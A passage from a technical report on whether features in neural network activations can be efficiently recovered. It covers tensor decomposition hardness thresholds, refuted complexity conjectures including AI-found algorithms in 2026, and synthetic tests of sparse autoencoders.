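where every entry of every feature is +1 or −1 at random and δ is a fixed positive number. The task is to estimate a₁. Making one feature slightly larger gives the algorithm a definite target, since otherwise nothing would distinguish one feature from another.

Suppose m grows like d^α. If α is below 3/2, some polynomial in the entries of T, with degree of order log d, estimates a₁ with an error that shrinks to zero as d grows. If α is above 3/2, every polynomial of degree up to some small power of d does no better in the limit than the constant estimate zero. For tensors of order t, the threshold for m is d^(t/2). The negative result still holds if the polynomials can also use the entries of the tensors of all lower orders.

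The second half of the theorem suggests, by the usual correspondence between degree and running time, that recovery takes time exponential in a power of d. These features would then be much harder to find than a planted clique, which a search can recover in quasi-polynomial time.

Checking a candidate remains easy above the threshold, and the hard part is producing a good one, as with the projection test in dictionary learning. For a million random features of length one in 4,096 dimensions, all with weight 1, multiplying T by a candidate direction u three times gives the sum of ⟨a, u⟩³ over all features a. The sum is about 1 for a true feature and typically about 0.015 for a random direction.

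Detection is easy here, so the proof could not follow the usual route of showing that detection is hard and concluding that recovery is too. Wein notes that a single degree-4 polynomial can distinguish T from a table of Gaussian noise with matching means and covariances, as long as m is well below d³, which is 69 billion for d = 4,096.

Wein instead had to bound directly how well a polynomial can estimate an entry of a₁. In the planted clique calculation, the edges of a purely random graph are independent, so different products of them are uncorrelated, but the entries of T are dependent because they all come from the same features. The proof therefore rewrites each polynomial in the entries of T as a polynomial in the independent +1s and −1s that make up the features. The average square of the polynomial is then the sum of its squared coefficients in this form. The proof recovers the original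 coefficients from the new ones, starting with the terms of highest degree and working down, which leads to the bound.

The theorem is evidence of hardness only when T contains some noise. Without noise, if δ = 0.1, every other feature adds a whole number to each entry of T, so the digits after the decimal point reveal a₁. Noise with a standard deviation well above 1 in each entry hides these digits, but Wein expects the polynomial that succeeds below the threshold to tolerate noise up to about d^(3/4), or 512 for d = 4,096. An auditor cannot use the digit trick because averages over a finite sample are always noisy.

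No reduction from a better-known problem supports the threshold, and Wein expects that a reduction from planted clique would need new ideas. But the best known algorithms stop working at the same threshold, and Wein's later survey lists tensor decomposition among the successes of the low-degree method.

### Feature counts and the thresholds

The next table applies the formulas to a layer with 4,096 dimensions and to Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304. The figures for efficient algorithms assume random directions and leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

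| Averages used | Limit | d = 2,304 | d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triples | Efficient algorithms, d^(3/2) | 111,000 | 262,000 |
| Triples | Unique decomposition, about d²/6 | 886,000 | 2.8 million |
| Products of four | Efficient algorithms, d² | 5.3 million | 16.8 million |
| Products of four | Unique decomposition, about d³/24 | 511 million | 2.9 billion |

Suppose a layer had a million features in random directions, about the number of columns in the largest Gemma Scope SAEs. With 4,096 dimensions, triple products would determine all of them, but no known efficient algorithm could recover them from those products. In Gemma-2-2B, triple products would not determine a million features. In both cases, a million is below the order-4 threshold.

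The theorem does not establish that the gap exists at these sizes. For order 3, Wein's explicit version of the lower bound applies only when m is at least 513 d^(3/2), and the threshold is much higher for polynomials of high degree. For d = 4,096, 513 d^(3/2) is 134 million features, far above the 2.8 million that T can determine. The explicit guarantee that recovery succeeds requires m to be below d^(3/2) by an even larger constant factor. The figure of 262,000 is therefore extrapolated from how the problem behaves as d grows.

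Order 4 would avoid the gap for a million features, but for d = 4,096 the table of products would have 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, compared with 6.9 × 10¹⁰ for triples. The amount of data may be less of an obstacle. If there are a million equally strong features and about ten are present at a time, the moment formula used earlier for a single hidden direction gives about 145 million activations, ignoring constant factors. That is well below the number used in published training runs.

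### Directions that are not random

Random directions in thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular, and the algorithms that reach d^(3/2) features depend on this. The directions for related concepts in a network may overlap much more. Kothari and colleagues make the weaker assumption that the directions are generic, which excludes only a negligible set of exact coincidences. Their efficient algorithm handles order-3 tensors with up to nearly 2d features, or about 8,200 for d = 4,096. They also show a limit for a broad class of methods that convert the tensor into a matrix and infer the number of features from its rank. If each feature must add the same amount to the rank, these methods cannot handle more than a fixed multiple of d features.

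Some algorithms work for any directions that satisfy an explicit condition. *Polynomial-time Tensor Decomposition under the Kruskal Condition and the Lovitz-Petrov Generalization* (Sivan, 2026) solves an open problem by giving the first polynomial-time algorithm under Kruskal's 1977 condition. The algorithm also works under a weaker condition, which for our tensor requires every group of s ≥ 2 features to span at least (2s + 2)/3 dimensions. This weaker condition limits m to 6,143 for d = 4,096 and rules out any three features lying in one plane. A feature for French legal text might violate it if its direction were the sum of the directions for French and for legal text.

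This weaker condition is useful to an auditor because a computer can check it efficiently, given a decomposition. If the condition holds, no other decomposition has as few terms. But this guarantee assumes exact arithmetic and a noiseless tensor, and it applies to far fewer features than the largest SAEs have columns.

At order 4, it matters much less whether the directions are random. *Polynomial-time Tensor Decompositions with Sum-of-Squares* considers arbitrary directions, each shifted slightly at random. Its algorithm recovers up to d²/10 features, or about 1.7 million for d = 4,096, and tolerates small errors in the tensor.

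### Sparsity, strength and correlation

When features are sparse, an algorithm can avoid the threshold by working on the raw activations. Averaging discards the information about which activations share a feature, and the algorithm of Arora and colleagues uses that information by comparing activations in pairs. It needs the feature directions to be nearly perpendicular, but random directions satisfy this even when m is as large as d¹⁰⁰, so there is no limit at d^(3/2). With d = 4,096, a million features and 8 present at a time, their formulas give about 220 billion activations and 10²⁶ operations, ignoring constant factors. This computation is huge but polynomial in the size of the problem, and Wein's theorem doesn't rule it out because the algorithm never uses the tensor.

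Differences in strength make some features easier to recover and others harder. If all the other features have half the weight of the largest one, the number of features at which Wein's lower bound begins to apply rises fourfold. The theorem doesn't cover the weaker features, which are presumably harder to find because the stronger ones act as noise. If two features are equally strong when present, but one occurs on one input in ten and the other on one in a thousand, their λ values are 0.072 and 0.001. Rare features were easier to find in the earlier calculations only because those calculations held each feature's share of the variance fixed. Here a rarer feature has a smaller share. An auditor could remove the strongest features first, but errors in estimating them would remain in the tensor and could hide the weaker ones.

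Correlation is a more basic problem, because it changes the formula for T. If two features tend to occur together, the terms that mix them no longer average to zero, and T is no longer a sum with one term per feature. *Beyond independent component analysis* (Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik, 2025) works out how much dependence is acceptable when there are as many features as dimensions. Apart from some exceptional cases, the features don't need to be fully independent, as long as knowing the strength of one never changes the expected strength of another. If this fails for even one ordered pair of features, a cumulant tensor generally no longer determines the dictionary.

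Features with random signs can satisfy this condition even if they often occur together, because the presence of one doesn't predict the sign of the other. Non-negative features, which SAEs assume, can't satisfy it if the presence of one makes another more likely. For example, if a "trial" feature makes a "judge" feature more likely, it also raises the "judge" feature's expected strength. Subtracting one activation from another, as Barak and colleagues suggest, makes each feature's strength symmetric around zero but doesn't remove the correlation between the two features.

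Arora and colleagues' pairwise comparisons work with more dependence between features, though probably not as much as text contains. Their most permissive theorem allows three features to occur together more often than they would if they were independent, but only by a factor of less than about d^(1/4), which is 8 for d = 4,096. If the features for "judge", "verdict" and "defendant" each appear in one passage in a thousand, and all three appear together in one in ten thousand, they occur together 100,000 times as often as they would by chance.

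## Hardness predictions that turned out wrong

Theorists can't yet prove that a hidden signal is infeasible to recover, and several predictions of hardness have been shown wrong since 2021. Researchers found fast algorithms for problems that low-degree or sum-of-squares bounds had suggested were hard, and in autumn 2026 AI systems refuted some of the best-known assumptions in complexity theory. Some of these results weaken the argument that planted clique and noisy non-Gaussian component analysis are hard, but none shows that either problem is easy.

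### Lattice reduction and exact values

Zadik, Song, Wein and Bruna and, separately, Diakonikolas and Kane found that lattice reduction, a fast method, can get past the moment barrier in non-Gaussian component analysis if the data take only a few exact values along the hidden direction v. If the values are +1 and −1, low-degree and sum-of-squares bounds suggest that a fast algorithm needs about d² data points, or about 17 million for d = 4,096. Lattice reduction needs only d + 1, or 4,097.

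Any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions satisfy a linear relation,

λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + ... = 0,

and ordinary linear algebra gives the weights λ. Projecting this relation onto v replaces each data point with its hidden sign s, which is +1 or −1:

λ₁s₁ + λ₂s₂ + ... = 0.

The searcher knows the weights and has to find signs that make the signed weights sum to zero. In an invented example with d = 2, the weights are −0.6, 1.2 and 1.8. The signs +1, −1 and +1 give −0.6 − 1.2 + 1.8 = 0, and the only other choice that works is to reverse all three. After finding the signs, the searcher can find v by solving linear equations.

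For d = 4,096 there are 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ patterns of signs to try. Lattice reduction avoids trying them all by turning the problem into a search for a short vector. It assigns each data point a vector with a 1 in its own position, zeros in the others, and a final entry equal to the point's weight λ times a very large number M. Whole-number combinations of these vectors form a lattice. Using the correct signs as coefficients makes the final entry zero, which leaves a vector of length 64. Combinations that don't balance the weights have a huge final entry, unless their coefficients are huge.

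The standard algorithm, LLL, subtracts multiples of one vector from another until the vectors are fairly short. It runs in polynomial time and guarantees a vector at most about 2^(d/2) times as long as the shortest one. That guarantee is weak, but if M is large enough, every wrong vector is longer than that bound, so LLL must return the correct signs.

Such a large M requires data with roughly d²/2 binary digits per number. For d = 4,096 that is more than eight million, whereas networks usually store each number in an activation with 16 or 32. Noise has the same effect as missing digits. If the values along v are off by a typical amount σ, and the weights have total length one, the correct signs give a sum of about σ instead of zero. The sums for wrong patterns scatter randomly around zero. There are so many of them that, once σ is well above 2^(−d), some are closer to zero than the correct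 sum. In 4,096 dimensions, rounding the data to 16 decimal places is enough to cause this.

With somewhat more data, exhaustive search can average out the noise and still identify v, but lattice reduction fails because it relies on digits that the noise has overwritten. The best known fast methods then need about d² data points again. The hardness theorem for continuous learning with errors requires some noise for the same reason. Without noise, the layers of data would have no thickness, and lattice reduction could find the hidden direction.

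### The low-degree conjecture

Theorists responded to such exceptions by restricting the low-degree method to noisy problems. Hopkins had stated a precise conjecture of this kind in a 2018 thesis. The version for graphs compares graphs generated by fair coin tosses with planted graphs, whose distribution stays the same when their vertices are relabelled. It conjectured that if polynomials of degree slightly above log n can't separate the two kinds, then no polynomial-time test can separate them reliably once fresh coin tosses have replaced a fixed fraction of the edges. The symmetry condition on the planted graphs excludes some tests based on error-correcting codes, which store messages so that they survive some corruption. A stronger version also predicted that if polynomials of degree D fail, any successful test should take about n^D steps.

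In 2025, Buhai, Hsieh, Jain and Kothari refuted the stronger version of the low-degree conjecture. *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) outlines their argument. Their planted graphs contain the values of a secret polynomial. Low-degree tests miss it because they combine only a few values at a time, and those few look random. For example, any three values of a quadratic can be arbitrary, but together they determine all the others. A decoder for error-correcting codes combines many values and recovers the polynomial even if noise has changed some of them. The decoder needs the right rows of the graph, and trying the possibilities takes n^O(log n) steps. Low-degree tests fail on these graphs up to a degree that is a power of n, so the conjecture had predicted a running time exponential in a power of n.

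The polynomial-time version, which matters most for claims that a problem has no efficient algorithm, remained open until Mao refuted it in July 2026. In Mao's construction, every vertex has a hidden label of order log n bits, and an algebraic formula in two vertices' labels determines whether they share an edge. In the simplest case, any set of up to about (log n)² edges is distributed exactly like independent coin tosses.

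The test picks some vertices as anchors and records which anchors each vertex in a second set is joined to. It multiplies these entries in small groups and puts the products in a table, with one column for each vertex in the second set. In a purely random graph, the columns are almost certainly linearly independent. In a planted graph, each product is a low-degree polynomial in the vertex's label, and there are fewer independent polynomials of that kind than columns, so the columns are linearly dependent. They remain dependent if noise randomises a small fixed fraction of the edges, and the test takes only about n² steps.

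The low-degree bounds remain theorems about polynomials, but the general rule for extending them to all efficient algorithms failed. Mao concludes that a valid rule would need a further condition. More symmetry could be that condition, but it can also remove the gap between what exhaustive search and efficient algorithms can detect. Mao cites a 2026 result by Hsieh and colleagues for planted distributions that stay the same under every reordering of the data's entries. If low-degree polynomials carry almost no signal up to a high enough degree, then no test, including exhaustive search, works once noise is added. The low-degree prediction is therefore correct in that case.

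Theorists have no general theory to use instead. *Rigorous Implications of the Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026) notes that the classical theory of average-case complexity doesn't help with input distributions like these. In the method's defense, both counterexamples use graphs designed around error-correcting codes, and nobody has found a similar algebraic pattern in planted clique. *Rigorous Low-Degree Implications for Planted Subgraph Detection* (2026), which appeared a month after Mao's paper, lists planted clique, sparse PCA and tensor decomposition among the problems whose thresholds the method has predicted correctly. But a prediction counts as correct when it matches the best known algorithms, so this record can't show whether everyone has missed a better algorithm.

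### Robust subspace recovery

A trained network is unlikely to contain an error-correcting code by accident, so a counterexample from ordinary statistics is more relevant to an auditor. Jia and Vijayaraghavan (2026), in *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery*, study data in which a small fraction of the points lie in a low-dimensional subspace, such as a line through the origin. The comparison data contain no such subspace, and each point is a Gaussian vector multiplied by a random number, so the lengths vary widely.

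The fast test for a line looks for two data points that lie on the same line through the origin, because two comparison points almost never do. But Jia and Vijayaraghavan construct planted data whose moments exactly match those of the comparison data up to an order that grows slowly with the dimension. Any method that relies only on those moments fails, however much data it has.

Placing the special points at the origin itself gives a stronger result. If d = 4,096 and one point in 64 is at the origin, the formula gives a sample size of about 530, with about eight points at the origin. Measuring lengths reveals those points immediately, but polynomials can't reliably separate the two kinds of data until their degree reaches roughly a power of d. A low-degree polynomial changes gradually near the origin, so it has almost the same value there as at a very short vector.

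Adding noise does not make the problem hard again, because the test still works if every point moves slightly or if comparison points replace a fixed fraction of the planted data.

This result doesn't contradict Hopkins's original conjecture, which required the comparison data to have independent entries. In Jia and Vijayaraghavan's comparison data, a point's coordinates all depend on its random length. But theorists have applied the low-degree method to many continuous problems that the conjecture didn't cover. Jia and Vijayaraghavan argue that the method misses algorithms that look for too many points in a very small region, and they conjecture that statistical query algorithms can't solve their problem either.

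An auditor can use algorithms of this kind because the auditor has individual activations. If some inputs activated only one feature, their activations would lie close to a single line, and comparing pairs of activations could reveal that line despite the low-degree bounds. Arora and colleagues' dictionary-learning algorithm also compares individual activations. This approach fails when dozens of features are present at once, because few activations then share a subspace of very low dimension. It also doesn't solve non-Gaussian component analysis, where the data are non-Gaussian in one direction and Gaussian in all the others. Jia and Vijayaraghavan say theorists still believe that problem is hard.

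### The exponential time hypothesis

The assumptions that fell in autumn 2026 concern the worst case instead of planted data. The exponential time hypothesis held that 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c > 0. According to Computational Complexity, OpenAI's algorithm takes

2^O(n log log n / √(log n))

steps, multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the formula. It also counts the solutions, and it works for conditions of any fixed length, not just three variables. OpenAI checked a slightly weaker bound in the proof language Lean, and Anthropic released its own proof soon afterwards. A month later, Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported a simpler one.

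The improvement on 2ⁿ grows very slowly. If the hidden constant is 1 and logarithms are base 2, the exponent is still about 0.97n for a million variables, and it falls to n/2 only when n reaches 2²⁵⁶, about 10⁷⁷. These figures are illustrative, since the real constant could be quite different.

Refuting the hypothesis removes the support for many lower bounds, but it provides a faster algorithm only for problems that translate into SAT without many extra variables. Computational Complexity points out that it gives no improvement for the travelling salesman problem, because the translation needs too many variables. A formula for finding a hidden direction would need variables for the direction's coordinates and for intermediate arithmetic on every data point. Even with one variable per dimension, the running time would be almost exponential in the dimension d.

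OpenAI and Anthropic's results also included more modest refutations of two other conjectures, which Bill Gasarch describes in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n given whole numbers add up to zero. Theorists had conjectured that no algorithm could improve on n² steps by a fixed power of n, but Anthropic found one that takes about n^1.9992. For a billion numbers, this reduces the number of steps by less than 2%, ignoring constant factors. For networks with whole-number distances, Anthropic also reduced the exponent for finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points from 3 to 2.9995.

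According to a draft from two years earlier included in Gasarch's post, people believed these conjectures mainly because many researchers had tried and failed to find better algorithms. Gasarch now suggests weaker replacements, such as an exponent of 1.5 for 3SUM, and jokes that they will hold until an AI disproves them too. The planted clique conjecture has more support, including proofs that several families of algorithms fail, but decades of failed attempts are also an important part of the evidence for it.

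### Learning with errors

Learning with errors (LWE) matters more here, because it supports the strongest hardness result for a hidden direction. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Han, Gao and Hu, September 2026) gives an algorithm that distinguishes LWE equations with n unknowns from random data in 2^Θ(n/ln ln n) steps, using only slightly more than n equations. The algorithm looks for short combinations of the equations in which the unknowns cancel. This leaves a combination of the small errors, which tends to be small, whereas random data would give an arbitrary number.

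The running time is barely subexponential, since the factor ln ln n only doubles between n = 1,000 and n = 5 × 10²⁰. The algorithm also works only for some sizes of error, depending on the modulus q of the LWE equations. When q grows like a power of n, the errors must grow more slowly than any power of n, and errors that grow like a power of n are covered only if q grows faster than any power. The standard proof that LWE is as hard as lattice problems needs errors of at least about √n, so when q is polynomial, the algorithm does not reach the cases this proof covers.

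At the end of November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for a structured form of learning with errors (LWE) that several encryption standards use. In ordinary LWE every coefficient is random, while the structured form makes encryption more efficient by generating a large block of coefficients from a short list of random numbers, using a fixed algebraic pattern. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the most practical attacks had ignored this pattern and treated structured lattices as if they were as hard as generic ones.

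Anthropic's algorithm exploits the pattern. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, gives the algorithm's running time as n^O(log n) when the number of structured components is fixed and their size n grows. The attack benefits most from this kind of growth, but the current standards keep n at 256 and add components to increase security. CIRG estimates that breaking even the smallest versions of these standards with the algorithm would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations.

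Continuous learning with errors does not use this pattern, and its hardness proof starts from arbitrary lattices. Anthropic told the cryptographers that it had found no better quantum attack on mainstream unstructured systems, and no better classical attack on mainstream systems, structured or unstructured. Some of Anthropic's other results strengthen the theory behind unstructured systems. CIRG regards this as meaningful evidence for their security. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) describes the generic problems as "apparently still standing".

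The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis affects some structured versions of learning with errors (LWE). Smart (2026), in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, presents a derivation that ChatGPT wrote with Smart's prompting. It expresses the LWE equations as a network of simple logical conditions and applies the theorem behind the new SAT algorithm. The equations have an algebraic pattern that keeps this network small, and most other problems lack such a pattern. In the basic case, the unknowns are all 0 or 1, and the attack is subexponential only if the errors are very small. According to the derivation, the attack would become useful only at astronomical sizes.

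### Which assumptions still support the planted problems

The table separates the assumptions that support hidden-signal problems from those that never did.

| Assumption or result | Status in early December 2026 | Role in the evidence on hidden signals |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds on statistical query, sum-of-squares and low-degree methods | Proved | Rule out particular families of algorithms |
| General low-degree conjecture | False | Extended low-degree bounds to all efficient algorithms |
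| Planted clique conjecture | Open | Supports the gap in sparse PCA |
| No efficient algorithm for unstructured LWE | Open, with subexponential algorithms for some error sizes | Supports the gap in continuous LWE |
| Structured LWE is hard for quantum computers | False for some versions as n grows | None |
| Exponential time hypothesis | False | None |
| 3SUM and shortest-path conjectures | False as stated | None |

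The failure of the general low-degree conjecture most weakens the evidence for computational gaps that no reduction supports. The clearest case is tensor decomposition, where Wein's low-degree bound is the main evidence that fast algorithms cannot recover more than about d^(3/2) features. The gaps in sparse PCA and continuous LWE are less affected because reductions also support them.

The statistical query and sum-of-squares bounds cover weak or balanced features in non-Gaussian component analysis, but the reductions from lattice problems don't.

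### Less safe, or better tested?

On one reading, these events make every remaining hardness assumption less safe. If AI systems can find algorithms that specialists missed for decades, the specialists' failure was weaker evidence of hardness than it seemed. Published results may also lag behind what some people know. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that they would not publish their methods. The weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and don't affect the post-quantum standards. But the statement shows that the lack of a published fast algorithm for a problem no longer implies that nobody has one.

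The opposite reading is that the remaining assumptions have survived an unusually hard test. Fortnow (2026) reports in *Open No More* that, in the work released in early October, OpenAI's system solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given, and that none of the results brings P versus NP closer to an answer. One of the results, a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, confirmed a hardness assumption.

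A problem's survival is stronger evidence that it is hard when people have tried harder to solve it. Anthropic studied unstructured lattices closely enough to find new results about them, but still reported no better attack. No comparable public report exists for planted clique or sparse PCA. Neither appears among the computer science titles in OpenAI's October collection, which could mean that the models failed or that nobody gave them the problem. CIRG has asked AI companies to publish what they tried, what they failed to solve and how much effort they made. Its request concerns cryptography, but the same information about planted problems would show whether their survival is strong evidence of hardness.

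## Sparse autoencoders tested for feature recovery

Theorems about planted problems concern what algorithms can do in principle, but the algorithms auditors use are sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Researchers have tested SAEs on synthetic activations with known features and on language models. SAEs often fail the synthetic tests. In most cases where researchers found the cause, a different encoder, sparsity setting or starting point fixed the problem, so the cause was not a computational barrier. SAEs trained on language models also give inconsistent results, but nobody knows the true features there, and no study so far can determine whether a computational barrier is part of the cause.

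### Good reconstruction without recovery

In a synthetic test, a researcher chooses a dictionary D, draws sparse strengths x at random, computes the activations Dx and trains an SAE on them. The usual score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). To compute it for dictionaries, *SynthSAEBench* (2026) pairs each SAE column with a different true feature and averages the absolute cosine similarities. A score of 1 means the two vectors in every pair lie along the same line.

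The MCC can be high even when an SAE misses many features, because it averages over the columns or the true features, whichever are fewer. A review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), describes a benchmark with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and SAEs with 4,096 columns. An SAE of that size could have a perfect MCC and still omit 12,288 features.

Accurate reconstruction is not evidence of recovery. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gave 3,200 features random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 present on each input, and gave the SAEs the correct number of columns and the correct sparsity. Three popular SAE designs explained 67% to 73% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. This is possible because columns pointing in the wrong directions can still add up to approximately the right activation.

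A fourth design, TopK, keeps a fixed number of the largest strengths for each activation. It recovered nearly all 3,200 features in one of the paper's two data settings. Because TopK is efficient, the other designs' failure in that setting can't be due to a computational barrier. The setting also exceeds two limits from earlier sections. With d = 100, the limits are √d = 10 features present at a time and d^(3/2) = 1,000 features in total, while this setting had 20 and 3,200. Both limits leave out constant factors and apply only to particular methods.

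### What a one-step encoder misses

The amortisation gap is the accuracy an SAE loses by computing all the feature strengths in one pass. Sparse coding, an older method, searches for the best strengths separately for each activation, in many small steps. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that the gap can't be zero if there are more features than dimensions and at least two features can be present at once, because no encoder made of one matrix multiplication followed by setting negative values to zero can then recover every sparse combination exactly.

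The dictionary of three directions 120 degrees apart, from the first section, shows why. Its features satisfy a + b + c = 0. Suppose the SAE's unit for a computes ⟨w, h⟩ for some vector w and replaces negative results with zero. It should output 1 when a is present alone at strength 1, and still output 1 when b is also present, so ⟨w, b⟩ = 0. The same argument with c gives ⟨w, c⟩ = 0. But a = −b − c, so ⟨w, a⟩ = 0 and the unit never responds to a. If strengths can't be negative, a search can still recover a and b from the activation a + b, because the sparsest explanation is that both are present at strength 1.

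The theorem concerns exact recovery of every possible combination. O'Neill and colleagues explain that it is compatible with earlier proofs that one-step encoders approximately recover most random combinations if their weights start close to the true dictionary.

Their main experiments used 16 features in 8 dimensions, with 3 present at a time, in three versions.

- *Known strengths.* When the encoders could learn from the true strengths, one with an extra hidden layer reached an MCC about 0.1 higher than the one-step encoder.
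- *Known dictionary.* The extra layer raised the MCC by nearly 10%, and a search that started from the SAE's output did best.
- *Neither known.* With 1,024 training activations, sparse coding beat the SAE by more than 10% on the strengths and by about 10% on the dictionary.

The gap in the first version was slightly larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions and 20 present at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as is likely in a language model, every method did worse on the third version, with MCCs falling from 0.7–0.8 to 0.5–0.6.

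Efficient methods reduce the amortisation gap, so it is not a computational barrier. But better encoders don't guarantee better features on a real model. O'Neill and colleagues trained three methods on the small language model GPT-2 and had another language model describe each feature and predict where it would be active. The median prediction score was 0.83 for the encoder with the extra layer and about 0.6 for both the ordinary SAE and sparse coding. Sparse coding had done best at recovering known features, so either its training on GPT-2 was poor, as O'Neill and colleagues suspect, or ease of description is a weak guide to recovery.

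### New combinations and larger dictionaries

The gap widens when features appear in combinations that were absent from the training data. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (March 2026) trained SAEs on some combinations and tested them on others. For example, feature 1 might appear in training only with feature 2, while feature 2 appears with either 1 or 3. An encoder can then learn to treat signs of feature 2 as evidence for feature 1, which fails on activations that contain 1 and 3. A separate search for each activation doesn't depend on which combinations were in the training data.

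In the same experiments, the SAE's dictionary was a bigger problem. The search recovered feature strengths well when given the true dictionary, at every size tested up to 10,000 features, though the paper gives the lowest MCC as 0.95 in one place and 0.83 in another. With the SAE's dictionary, the search did little better than the SAE's encoder because many columns pointed in the wrong directions.

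Classical dictionary learning, which alternates between searching for strengths and updating the columns, did better than SAEs on small problems. With 100 features in 47 dimensions and 10 present at a time, its MCC rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 once it had 1,000 activations. SAEs did not close the gap when given more data. But the classical method also failed on large problems. At 5,000 features, its columns had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones, and at 10,000 its MCC was about 0.3.

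Too little data or poor optimisation is a more likely explanation for this result than computational hardness, although hardness would produce the same kind of result. The experiment increased the number of dimensions, d, in proportion to the number of features and kept the number of active features fixed. If the feature directions are close to random, Arora and colleagues' algorithm provably solves such problems with enough data, and a fixed number of active features falls further below the √d limit as d grows. Their proof doesn't fully cover the experiment, because it excludes feature strengths close to zero, which the experiment included.

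### When the true features have a worse score

An SAE can also fail because its training objective gives wrong features a better score than the true ones. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* derives an exact solution for a class of SAEs and shows that they generally don't recover the features fully unless the features are extremely sparse. Tang and colleagues point out that the analysis covers only SAEs that use the same weights in the encoder and the decoder.

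Recovery can fail because the SAE's loss does not include the true feature strengths. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* gives an explicit term for the difference between this loss and one on the true strengths, and the term vanishes under extreme sparsity. In the example with three directions, suppose the encoder and decoder both use the true features. If only a is present, at strength 1, its inner products with a, b and c are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the encoder correctly outputs (1, 0, 0). If a and b are both present at strength 1, the inner products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The encoder then outputs (0.5, 0.5, 0), half the true strengths, and the rebuilt activation has a squared error of 0.25. When such combinations are common, training may lower the error by moving the columns away from the true features. The paper proposes a reweighted loss, which improved recovery in its experiments but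 did not remove the problem in general.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, show that whether an SAE recovers the true features can depend on the average number of units it may use per activation. Their synthetic data had 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with 11 present on average and correlations between them. An SAE allowed 11 units learned the true features, but one allowed only 5 learned mixtures of them. The mixtures gave a mean squared error of 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of an SAE with the true dictionary and the same limit of 5.

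Mixtures do better under a tight limit because one column can cover its own feature and part of another that often accompanies it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when the limit is too low, the true dictionary is not even a local minimum of the expected error. In a smaller experiment with 5 features, 2 of them present on average, they started an SAE at the true dictionary with the limit set to 1.8, and training moved it away from that dictionary.

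They conclude that most SAEs in common use have limits that are too low. Nobody knows the correct limit for a language model, but they suggest choosing the one at which the SAE's columns are closest to perpendicular. This rule found the correct limit in their synthetic data. However, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites later work by Chanin in which the limit that gave the best directions differed from the one that best reproduced when each feature was active. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* shows that, in general, achieving one of these goals does not guarantee the other. It also shows that the objective can reward merging or splitting features even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

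### Comparing the loss at the true dictionary

On planted data, researchers can tell whether the objective or the optimisation failed by comparing the trained SAE's loss with that of an SAE that has the true dictionary, on the same data and at the same sparsity setting. If the true dictionary has the lower loss, optimisation failed, because training missed a better solution. If the true dictionary has the higher loss, the objective is wrong, and better optimisation would not recover the features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report a case of a wrong objective, in which the loss was 2.73 for the trained SAE and 4.88 for the true dictionary.

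The following example, invented for this report, produces both outcomes. Two features, f₁ = (1, 0) and f₂ = (0.6, 0.8), have strength 1 whenever they are present. The SAE has two units and uses only the one with the larger strength on each activation.

In the first data set, each activation contains one of the two features, which are equally common. The true dictionary rebuilds every activation exactly, so its loss is 0. But training can stop at a point where the first unit responds to both features and the second never responds. The best output for the first unit is then the midpoint of the two features, (0.8, 0.4). It misses each feature by 0.2 in one coordinate and 0.4 in the other, which gives a loss of 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.2. No small change to the weights lowers this loss.

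In the second data set, half the activations contain both features, a quarter contain only f₁ and a quarter contain only f₂. When both are present, the activation is (1.6, 0.8). An SAE with the true dictionary can use only one column, so its lowest possible squared error on these activations is 0.64 and its average loss is 0.32. If the column for f₂ is replaced with one that points along f₁ + f₂, the SAE reconstructs every activation exactly except those that contain only f₂, where the squared error is 0.2. The average loss falls to 0.05.

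| Data | Loss at the true dictionary | Loss of the wrong dictionary | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature at a time | 0 | 0.20 | Optimisation failed |
| Both features on half the activations | 0.32 | 0.05 | Objective is wrong |

The first data set is a numerical version of the stuck SAE from Tang and colleagues. They also prove that for every way an encoder can merge features, there is a local minimum with that pattern. Their proof assumes that features almost never occur together, and it doesn't establish how often training ends in such a minimum.

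The loss at the true dictionary depends on how the SAE computes strengths, which complicates the comparison. With the three directions 120 degrees apart, the true dictionary had an error of 0.25 on a + b with a one-step encoder, but a search for the best strengths would reduce that to zero. Researchers can check for this by computing the loss both ways. If the true dictionary has the lower loss only with the search, the encoder is the problem.

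### Why failed optimisation is not a computational barrier

A failed optimisation shows only that one algorithm, from one starting point, did not find a better solution. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give an example with the same 50 features. They trained one SAE with an initial limit of 2 active units and gradually raised the limit to the correct 11. This SAE kept many wrong features, even though the true dictionary should have almost no error with 11 active units. They trained another with an initial limit of 20 and lowered it to 11, and it learned the correct features. Both runs used the same data, final objective and number of training steps.

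A computational barrier would also make training stop at a higher loss than the true dictionary's, so this outcome is consistent with one. But nobody has provided a reduction, or a lower bound on a broad family of methods, for the data in any of these experiments.

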